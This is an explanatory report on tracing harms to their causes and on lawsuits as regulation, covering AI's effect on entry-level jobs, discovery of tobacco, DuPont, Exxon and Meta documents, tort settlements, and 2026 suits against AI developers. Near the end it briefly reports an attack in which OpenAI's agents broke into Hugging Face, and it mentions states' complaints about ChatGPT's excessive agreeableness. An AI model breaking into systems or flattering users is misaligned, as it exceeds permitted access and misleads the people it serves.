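In 2024 Vermont passed a law to charge large fossil-fuel producers for part of the state's climate costs, in proportion to their emissions. The state needs an attribution method to calculate each producer's bill, but that does not show that attribution findings persuaded any legislator to vote for the law. A direct test of persuasion would give readers a report of a heatwave, randomly include an attribution estimate in some copies, and compare the two groups' views on policy.

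### AI and entry-level jobs

The dispute over young workers' jobs is a good test of whether researchers can trace a particular harm to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up, and divides them into five groups. The less exposed occupations are the baseline for comparison, like the climate without warming in climate attribution studies.

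Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs.

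Occupations more exposed to AI, such as software development, differ from less exposed ones, such as cleaning, in many other ways. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors therefore compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations again, controlling for some of these differences.

| What the comparison controls for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
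| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the AI diagnosis is flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure uses data from before 2020 and may miss how the increases affected office work. Controlling for education changes the gap much more, but the result is hard to interpret. The control removes a real confounder if the pandemic damaged students' education, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university. With all three controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise, so the data are compatible with a large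 effect or none.

The trend before ChatGPT is a further complication. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, but the remaining 17 took the gap below its 2018–2019 level, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a national survey, which is compatible with zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. Some jobs may have moved to employers outside the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say they are describing a pattern, not estimating what AI caused.

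### The remote-work explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains more of the decline. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues nearby, so a firm whose staff work at home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do from home, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77.

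The study used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In one of its main analyses, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.34 percentage points more in occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed to AI. When the same analysis included both AI exposure and remote work, the AI figure shrank to 0.41 points, while the figure for remote work fell only from 1.69 to 1.42. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 later reduced their junior share by about one percentage point more than similar firms that had not.

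The timing gives their explanation some support. The blogger forklightning notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. AI cannot have caused that part of the decline, though it may have caused some of the later fall.

But the comparison between the two explanations is uneven. Lambert and Schindler measure remote work by what employers offered, and AI by what a language model could in theory do. If the AI measure is worse, their analysis will attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. They simulated this problem and found that random errors were very unlikely to produce their result, but that doesn't rule out a systematic error from confusing what AI can do with what firms use it for. Their data also end in 2025, while the gap in the ADP data continued to widen into 2026.

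When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The payroll study identifies junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler use job titles and work histories, mostly from LinkedIn. Neither study can settle whether AI or remote work caused the fall, and both may have contributed. Remote work could even have made AI easier to adopt, because tasks that people can do from home on a computer are easier to automate.

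Evidence from Canada does not fit well with the claim that AI is causing the decline in youth hiring. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs more vulnerable to replacement.

### What a comparison without AI would need

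A credible comparison would start with records of which firms use AI, for which tasks and since when. Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink have taken this approach in 41 countries. People Matters' *AI adoption boosts senior hiring by 6.7% while junior jobs fall 3%* reports that firms using AI employed more senior people and fewer junior ones over five years. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to rely on experienced staff may be more likely to adopt it. Fisher raised the same objection about smokers, and the effect here is only a few per cent.

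Researchers therefore need differences in AI use that are unrelated to a firm's plans or its policy on remote work. A large employer could introduce an AI system in randomly chosen offices first and record hiring in all of them for several years. Where that is impossible, economists should at least test their method on the years before 2022, because an "AI effect" in 2019 would mean the method is measuring something else.

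Even a perfect experiment inside one employer would miss part of the effect. A firm that uses AI may take customers from a rival that does not, and the rival then hires fewer beginners too. Comparing the two firms as if AI had not affected the rival would understate the damage. If the rival instead hired the graduates whom the first firm turned away, the comparison would overstate it. Climate scientists avoid this problem by simulating the whole planet with and without emissions, using physical laws that they can check against past climates. Economists have no model of the whole economy that is nearly as reliable, so they must find firms and places that AI has not yet reached, and these become scarcer each year.

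## Internal company documents brought out by lawsuits

Outsiders trying to trace a harm to its cause may be repeating research that a company has already done in private. Cigarette makers studied nicotine, DuPont tested its workers' blood and Exxon modelled the climate. The public learned much of what the cigarette makers and DuPont knew through lawsuits, which gave plaintiffs a right to see the companies' files.

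### How discovery works

Discovery is the pre-trial stage of a civil lawsuit, when each side can demand evidence from the other. In the United States, once a claim survives the defendant's first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiff's lawyers can request documents, send written questions and question witnesses under oath. A judge can order a company to comply and penalise it if it refuses. The company may withhold confidential ("privileged") legal advice unless it used that advice to further a crime or fraud.

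A plaintiff can ask for anything relevant to the claim, including drafts and private notes from decades earlier. A regulator can usually demand only what its statute covers, and a journalist cannot compel anyone to hand over documents. But the evidence in a lawsuit goes to the lawyers first, and it often stays confidential unless someone uses it in open court, or a judge or settlement makes it public.

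### The tobacco papers

Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, writes that cigarette companies handed over almost no internal documents in lawsuits from the 1950s through the 1970s. Personal injury cases in the 1980s brought out about 1.7 million pages.

The next disclosure came on 12 May 1994, when Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of leaked papers from a "Mr Butts". Cummings and Pollay report that a paralegal at a law firm representing the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson had copied them. Glantz gave the papers to the university library, and *The move to open* recounts that the tobacco companies sued and lost. One of the studies based on the papers, *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), found that between 1962 and 1984 employees of Brown and Williamson and British American Tobacco had researched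 nicotine's effects as a drug.

The leak came to only about 4,000 pages. Walburn and her colleagues thought there was more to find, though some other lawyers thought there was little. Their clients, Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross, sued the industry in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. Over four years the lawyers obtained about 35 million pages, many of them padding, including thousands of pages about the beetles that eat tobacco.

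The companies objected to almost every request, and their lawyers claimed not to understand terms such as "smoking and health". The plaintiffs spent 16 months fighting for the companies' own document indexes, which helped them find the important documents. They also suspected that the companies had routed scientific research through lawyers so they could call it privileged. Courts agreed that many of the documents in dispute were scientific research rather than legal advice, and that others fell under the exception for crime or fraud. Near the end of the trial, the companies had to release about 40,000 of the disputed documents.

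Walburn was an advocate and chose the most damaging examples, but anyone can check the original documents. In 1958 three British scientists toured the American companies and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1969 a Philip Morris researcher wrote that cigarette smoke was "of course" a drug, but warned against promoting it as one because saying so outside the company could invite regulation. According to another memo, the industry denied that smoking was addictive because its lawyers could not argue in court that addicted smokers had freely chosen to continue.

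The 1958 report is evidence of what the companies knew, and the two later papers are evidence of why they said otherwise. Their reasons matter more in a fraud case, because a company that is merely wrong about its product has not lied. Those reasons were also much harder to establish from outside the companies. Doll and Hill could show that smoking was linked to cancer, but no study of patients could have shown what executives believed.

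The 1998 settlement required the companies to keep the documents in a public depository in Minneapolis. The companies said they settled because they could not get a fair trial in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008).

### The 2006 racketeering judgment

The federal government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. In her final opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) found that the companies had schemed to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. She found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, though scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The companies acknowledged this evidence internally while running a joint campaign to deny it in public.

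The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Kessler also found the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents, but that the government failed to prove they had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. An appeals court had already ruled out the largest financial remedies. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrections, but the first did not appear on prime-time television and in major newspapers until November 2017, as *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports.

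Her order also extended the companies' duty to publish documents from smoking lawsuits until September 2021. *Transparency as a remedy against racketeering* (Muggli, Crystal and Klausner, 2014) describes how hard this was to enforce. In 2011 the companies asked to close the Minneapolis depository, arguing that their websites made it unnecessary. Library staff compared the catalogues and found over 100,000 documents missing from the websites. The companies withdrew the request. A later review returned more than 2,300 documents that the companies had moved into a closed room at the depository.

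### DuPont and PFAS

A lawsuit by a single plaintiff can also bring out internal documents. In 1999 Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying, sued the chemical company DuPont, which had a landfill beside his land. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained about 110,000 pages of company documents. Many concerned PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon. PFOA is one of the PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals that barely break down in nature.

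The papers showed that DuPont had known for decades that PFOA harmed laboratory animals. It had measured the chemical in workers' blood and, in 1984, found it in local drinking water but did not tell residents. Bilott sent the evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency in 2001. Three years later the agency accused DuPont of breaking a law that already required companies to report substantial risks, but it had learned that the information was missing only because a farmer sued.

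A later settlement paid for new research on about 69,000 people, which found probable links between PFOA and six diseases. The company's papers had not established what the chemical had done to the residents. Discovery can reveal only what a company learned, so establishing harm may also require new studies.

### How accurate Exxon's projections were

The best-known oil company papers were made public by journalists, a research group and ExxonMobil itself, not through legal discovery. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) uses these archives. Among 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, it identifies seven internal memos and five published papers that projected future temperatures. These 12 documents contained 16 projections, 12 of them from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues.

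They counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the observed trend by no more than the margin of error. They ran the test once for warming over time, and once adjusting for any difference between the actual rise in greenhouse gases and the rise each projection assumed. Because some documents contained several versions of the same projection, they also did a count that included each set only once.

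| Test | All 16 projections | 12 separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 accurate (63%) | 10 accurate (83%) |
| Warming adjusted for actual greenhouse gas levels | 12 accurate (75%) | 9 accurate (75%) |

On average, the projections gave 0.20°C of warming per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C, about the same as academic and government models. A second measure, the skill score, compares a projection's error with the error of assuming no warming at all:

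Skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no change)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than a forecast of no warming scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67%, so their typical error was about a third of that forecast's. The company's own models scored slightly higher, at 72 to 75%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38 to 66%.

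Vague projections pass the test of accuracy more easily, because wide error bars make a match more likely. Two members of the Supran team have also given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund supported the work. These ties don't change the arithmetic, which others can repeat. A more important limitation is that a projection can prove accurate without anyone having been certain of it at the time. Nobody in 1982 could have known that a projection for 2019 would prove accurate.

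The evidence against the company is therefore stronger for later years. In 2000, after two decades of Exxon's own modelling, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although warming was plainly under way and the company's scientists had been making such predictions since the 1970s.

### Whether disclosure was a turning point

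In *Open doorway to truth*, Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues count about 70 million pages of released tobacco documents, and believe few single events have done as much for tobacco control as their release. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates a change in health policy to the first document studies in 1995. Until then, officials and campaigners had often treated cigarette companies as partners. The internal documents revealed that the companies knew their voluntary agreements did not work and used them to avoid regulation.

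The timing makes it hard to argue that disclosure turned the public against smoking. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25% in the mid-1990s, before most of the papers appeared. By 2005 the figure was about 21%, so the decline did not speed up in the following decade. The Food and Drug Administration was already investigating nicotine when Glantz's box arrived, and Mississippi brought the first state lawsuit only 11 days later. The papers probably changed what plaintiffs could prove, and whom officials trusted, more than what smokers believed. As *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* notes about one attempt to sway an expert report, documents can show what companies tried to do without showing that it worked.

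The oil companies' documents have had less legal effect than the tobacco companies', probably for several reasons. Tobacco companies hid facts about their own product, such as how they controlled its nicotine. Exxon's main conclusions were close to what independent scientists had published, and Exxon published some of its own in journals, so a defendant can argue that governments and customers already knew. A smoker can also say that a lie kept them buying the cigarettes that made them ill, whereas someone whose house floods may never have bought petrol from the company they sue. Many American climate cases have also spent years in disputes over which court may hear them, before discovery could begin.

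Documents also have to help prove the legal claim before the court. New York obtained many internal papers from ExxonMobil, but it sued the company for misleading investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate rules, and lost in 2019. The judge said he was deciding a securities case and was not excusing the company's part in climate change.

### What social media and AI cases have disclosed

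The closest recent parallel to the tobacco papers is in social media. A brief unsealed in November 2025, in a federal case brought by American school districts and others, describes a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing it. The company says the method was flawed because participants' answers reflected what they already believed about social media. That objection is reasonable, since participants knew whether they had stopped, but it justifies designing a better study rather than keeping the first one private. At a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, jurors saw an internal estimate that more than four million children below Instagram's minimum age of 13 were using the app in 2015.

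In the best-known disclosures from AI developers, copyright suits brought out messages in which Meta employees worried about downloading pirated books, and Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI exposed its founders' private notes about control of the company. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, their complaint relied heavily on his conversations with ChatGPT, which they had found on his phone. None of this is comparable to decades of internal research on a product's effects. Either the companies have not done such research, which would be worse for anyone studying a slow harm, or they have done it and nobody has obtained it.

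During discovery in a copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Records like these could help researchers test whether long-term use changes people, if they were linked to what later happened to users. But the lawyers and their experts received the conversations to look for copied articles, under rules that keep them confidential.

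### Duties to write risks down

Discovery gives companies a reason not to create evidence, so lawyers advise them against putting dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as an example of a company's internal discussion of a danger helping the plaintiffs.

Casper and his co-authors propose requiring developers to document matters such as their risk assessments, security and plans for shutting a system down. Regulators would see everything, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare one company's records with those of its competitors. A developer that wrote down a danger and ignored it would then look worse than one that dealt with it, so each would have a reason to improve its safety work. They call this the "7D effect", short for a duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangerous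 deeds.

Suppose a written risk assessment is worth $2 million to a company because it helps engineers fix problems, but there is a 10% chance that a plaintiff will obtain it and use it to win an extra $50 million in damages. The expected cost is $5 million, so the company does better not to write it. Now suppose the law imposes a $10 million penalty for a missing assessment, with a 50% chance of detection. Writing the assessment then also avoids an expected $5 million penalty. That raises its benefit to $7 million, which exceeds the expected cost, so the company does better by complying.

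The weakness is that an inspector can easily see whether an assessment exists, but not whether it is candid. A company could file a bland report and discuss the real problem by phone. There is good evidence that firms under legal threat behave this way. A Philip Morris research official wrote a note about sending documents to a laboratory in Germany and destroying letters that reached his home. Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Fined for Deleting E-Mails* reports that in 2004 Judge Kessler fined the company and its parent $2.7 million for deleting emails after she had ordered them to preserve records. Philip Morris called the loss inadvertent. Muggli and colleagues say that tobacco companies' later document policies aimed largely to limit what employees wrote to one another. The companies also withheld about 61% of the 328,000 documents dated 2004 to 2013 as privileged or confidential.

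Companies in other industries have the same habit. In 2024, the judge in the government's search monopoly case against Google, which also develops frontier AI, criticised the company for going to great lengths to avoid a paper trail. Google had set its internal chats to delete after 24 hours by default.

These cases show that companies respond to the threat of discovery by writing less. But the companies either had no documentation duties or were defying court orders, so the cases do not show that such duties make the problem worse. A better test would compare how much firms record, and how frankly, before and after a duty takes effect. Until someone does that, the safest duties are those that leave little room for tactful wording, such as a requirement to run named tests and keep the raw results. The law can also protect employees who report that something is missing. DuPont's failure to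 report what it knew about PFOA suggests that outsiders must be able to check as well.

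## Mass lawsuits and settlements as a form of regulation

Lawsuits can act as regulation when so many people sue over one product that its makers accept new rules to end the cases. American states won such rules from the cigarette companies in 1998, and nearly every state won them from Meta in August 2026. Nine states are now suing OpenAI, and a group of nonprofits has asked a California court to stop five companies from building more capable AI models.

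### How separate injuries become one case

A mass tort is a large number of injury claims against the same defendants, handled together. Proof is expensive, and pooling the claims lets victims share the cost. Suppose it costs $5 million to show that a product can cause a disease, and each victim's claim is worth $200,000. Nobody would sue alone, but 1,000 victims could split the cost and pay $5,000 each.

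Because no court can try thousands of cases one by one, American judges group them for the pre-trial stages and choose a few for test trials, known as bellwethers. The verdicts don't bind the other plaintiffs, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth. After the research on DuPont's chemical PFOA, plaintiffs won the first three jury trials. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims, an average of roughly $189,000 each. These cases were much easier to prove because DuPont had promised in an earlier settlement not to dispute that PFOA could cause the diseases that the researchers linked to it. Plaintiffs had to show only that PFOA had caused their own illness.

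For four decades, cigarette companies defeated or outlasted hundreds of suits by smokers, often by persuading juries that the smokers had known the risks. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover the public money it had spent on treating poor smokers. This avoided the companies' usual defence, because the state had not chosen to take those risks. Most other states filed similar suits. Their combined claims were large enough to threaten the companies, which could settle them by agreeing to terms that no court would have imposed.

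### The 1998 tobacco settlement

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The other four states had settled separately. A broader national deal had failed in June, when the Senate did not pass the law needed to carry it out. The states gave up their claims for the cost of treating smokers, but individual smokers could still sue.

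The companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years, and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes. Each year's payment starts from a base sum, which has been $9 billion since 2018. It rises with inflation and falls with sales. If the companies ship V cigarettes in a year, fewer than the V₀ they shipped in 1997, then before inflation and other adjustments:

Payment = base × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − V/V₀)]

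When shipments are 40% below the 1997 level, for example, a base of $9 billion gives a payment of about $5.5 billion. The companies split the payment by market share, so it works much like a tax. At 1997 sales of about 24 billion packs, $9 billion comes to 38 cents a pack. The companies passed the cost on to smokers, raising wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack in the month they signed the settlement.

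A company that had not signed the settlement could have undercut those that had. To prevent this, the states passed laws that make such companies put money into escrow as security against future claims, at a rate per cigarette similar to what the signatories pay. A state that does not enforce its law can lose part of its settlement payment. These laws protected public health by keeping cheap cigarettes off the market, but they also protected the largest companies from competition.

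The companies also accepted limits on marketing. They gave up cartoon characters, billboards, advertisements on public transport, branded clothing and paid product placement in films. They closed the industry's lobbying institute and its research council, the successor to the committee that Clarence Cook Little had directed, and paid for a new foundation to discourage young people from smoking.

The agreement did not specify how the states should spend the money. In *Tobacco Settlement*, the US Government Accountability Office (2007) found that between 2000 and 2005 the states allocated about 30% of it to health care and 23% to budget shortfalls, but less than 4% to tobacco control. Several states raised cash immediately by selling bonds backed by future payments, and North Carolina used part of its share to help tobacco growers.

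### What the settlement did to smoking

The share of American high-school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. It is hard to tell how much of this decline was due to the settlement. Every state settled at about the same time and prices rose nationally, so researchers have no states without a settlement to use as a comparison. Many states also raised cigarette taxes in those years.

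*The effect of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement on prenatal smoking* (Levy and Meara, 2006) compared smoking during pregnancy before and after the sudden price rise. Prices rose by 45 cents, or 21%, which earlier research implied should reduce such smoking by 7 to 21%. Records of 10 million births between January 1996 and February 2000 showed a much smaller fall after allowing for the existing downward trend. Pregnant women who still smoke may be unusually addicted, so the result may not apply to other smokers. But it is a reason not to credit the settlement with the whole decline.

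The evidence for the anti-smoking foundation is better, because its television campaign reached some areas more than others. Smoking among school students fell from 25.3% to 18% between 1999 and 2002. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared these areas and attributed about 22% of the fall, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign.

The marketing limits achieved less because the companies moved their spending elsewhere. King and Siegel (2001) found that after the settlement, advertising for youth brands in magazines popular with young people rose from $58.5 million in 1998 to $67.4 million in 1999, then fell to $59.6 million in 2000, still above the 1998 level. The companies' total spending on advertising and promotion more than doubled between 1998 and 2003, mostly because of price discounts, which partly offset the price rise.

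Critics also say that the settlement gave states a stake in cigarette sales. It did, but the stake gives any one state little reason to tolerate smoking, because each state receives a fixed percentage of a national total. If a state with a 2% share persuades its residents to buy 10 million fewer packs a year, total payments fall by about $3.7 million before inflation, but that state loses only about $74,000.

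The states have a strong reason to keep the tobacco companies solvent, because the companies owe them settlement payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers of "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. State attorneys general had sued the company a few years earlier, but after this warning, attorneys general from more than 30 states asked the court to reduce the bond.

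### Opioids and PFAS

Lawyers for the states tried to avoid the spending problem when they sued over opioid painkillers. In 2022 three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson completed settlements worth up to $26 billion. States and local governments must spend at least 85% of the money on dealing with the opioid crisis, and the distributors must pool their data so that an independent body can spot suspicious orders. But by then illegally made fentanyl caused most opioid deaths, so better control of prescription drugs came too late to prevent most of them.

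In 2023 the chemical company 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers $10.3 billion to $12.5 billion to test for PFAS and remove them. The payments run until 2036. This settlement pays mainly for cleaning up existing pollution, whereas the tobacco agreement also made each new cigarette more expensive.

The opioid cases also tested public nuisance, the legal theory that a defendant has unreasonably interfered with the health or safety of the community. It appeals to states because they can show harm across a population without tracing each injury. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law does not cover making and selling lawful products.

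### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms and that this was a substantial factor in harming a young woman known as Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million to punish the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay because Section 230 of a 1996 federal law shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

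Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused harm regardless of the content. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal too. The appeal matters for more than 3,300 similar cases in California's courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If a quarter of the plaintiffs in the state cases each won $6 million, the companies would owe about $5 billion. If the appeal court rejects Kuhl's distinction between design and content, most of the claims could fail.

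The companies have since avoided a second verdict. Two more teenagers' cases reached jury selection in late October, but *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that all the defendants settled and that the next test trials are due in March. A company can settle the cases it is most likely to lose and take the others to trial, so the verdicts may not represent the remaining claims.

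Meta also settled with the states in August, about a week into a trial over whether it had designed harmful features and misled the public. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) puts the multistate total at $17.1 billion and says the more widely reported $18 billion seems to include a separate deal with Texas. By default, teenagers are limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and have no access between midnight and 6am. Meta must hide "like" counts on teenagers' accounts and pay an independent auditor to check whether the measures work. The two sides asked for a consent judgment so that a judge can enforce the terms (Oregon Department of Justice, *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment*, 2026).

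About $5.3 billion of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying a matching amount, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. Like the tobacco escrow laws, this condition addresses the problem that a settlement binds only the companies that sign it. It is weaker than those laws because it rewards the states for bringing in rivals but imposes no cost on the rivals. However, none of the reported terms ties the states' income to how much time teenagers spend on Meta's platforms.

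The money is unlikely to change Meta's behaviour by itself. The $18 billion, spread over ten years, comes to $1.8 billion a year, about 0.9% of the company's 2025 revenue. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026) points out that the feed designed to keep users engaged remains the default, and that states have no binding duty to spend the money on young people. The lack of a binding spending duty repeats a mistake of the 1998 tobacco settlement that the opioid settlements had corrected.

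### The 2026 suits against AI developers

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* lists the claims as deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court.

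On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. Much of the evidence is what OpenAI's leaders have said about the danger. Florida claims that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", in a passage of the motion quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

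Eight more states, including Iowa, Kansas and Arizona, sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance (Report.az, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). They want damages, penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that these are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it has added protections for younger users and will keep improving them (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). The filings are the latest reported step.

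The nonprofits' suit, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, goes furthest. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* names the plaintiffs as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. The nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's law against unfair business practices. Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026) reports that they want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. No ruling has been reported yet.

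The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004 private plaintiffs have been able to use this California law only if they lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff and resources to fight a practice, so the nonprofits have a plausible argument. A ban would be a much larger step, because a judge would have to find that ordinary consumer law lets a court halt an industry's research, when California's legislature has passed laws that regulate that research without forbidding it.

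### Whether liability can work for AI

Some AI injuries leave unusually good evidence because a stored conversation shows exactly what a chatbot told a person and when. Kaley's jury, by contrast, had to infer the effect of an endless feed. Plaintiffs' lawyers must still prove that the conversation made a difference to someone who may already have been ill or violent. On 25 November, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss private suits over the Florida State shooting, arguing that established law does not recognise the claims. In California, developers can no longer use the defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

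Slow harms from AI are much harder to sue over than harms from smoking, even with perfect evidence of cause. A graduate who can't get hired because AI does junior work has suffered a real loss, but competition for jobs violates no legal right. The same is true of citizens who lose influence as governments come to depend on them less. The cigarette suits succeeded partly because courts already recognised cancer as an injury and its treatment has a price.

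Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. If it is, plaintiffs in many states can win by proving that it was defective, without proving that the company was careless. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only where they concerned the app's design. The parties later settled, so no appeal court has reviewed the decision. The European Union's new product liability directive resolves the question there by expressly covering software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

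AI companies can argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, which the US constitution protects. The argument that won Kaley's case, that the design did the damage whatever the content, fits a chatbot less well, because the excessive agreeableness that the states complain about in ChatGPT is in what it writes. But Section 230 gives AI companies less protection, because it covers material that someone else provides, and their own models generate the answers. Settlements can bypass the constitutional question. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes critics who think the states won concessions from Meta that would have been unconstitutional in a law. If they are right, settlements can regulate more than legislatures can, with less public debate.

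Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a loss larger than it can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $500 million. If it considers only its own money, it will spend no more than that to remove the risk, which is a twentieth of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers charged riskier developers more. But Athrappully reports that the nonprofits cite a November filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

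In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was risking a much larger one. In the example above, the company could not pay $950 billion of the damage. If 100 smaller accidents happen for every catastrophe, courts could recover that sum by adding $9.5 billion to the damages for each smaller accident. This would give companies an incentive to reduce the risk before a catastrophe happens. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an accident that did $10 million of damage would normally support less than $100 million in punitive damages. Weil's proposal would probably need legislation to work at the scale he has in mind.

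Damages also come late. The first smokers sued in 1954, 44 years before the tobacco settlement. The states' case against Meta was much quicker, but it still took nearly three years from filing to settlement. METR estimated that the length of task AI models can complete has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, it would double about eight times during a case that long.

Plaintiffs can avoid this delay by asking for an injunction, a court order to do or stop something, before the damage happens. Florida and the nonprofits have done so, and besides predictions they can cite real incidents, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But Tom's Hardware notes that an order under the Florida law would probably have no force outside the state. A California order could apply to the five defendants and still leave their competitors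 free to continue. The judge would also have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, and existing measures can give different answers when researchers change the tasks.

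## What voluntary industry pledges have achieved

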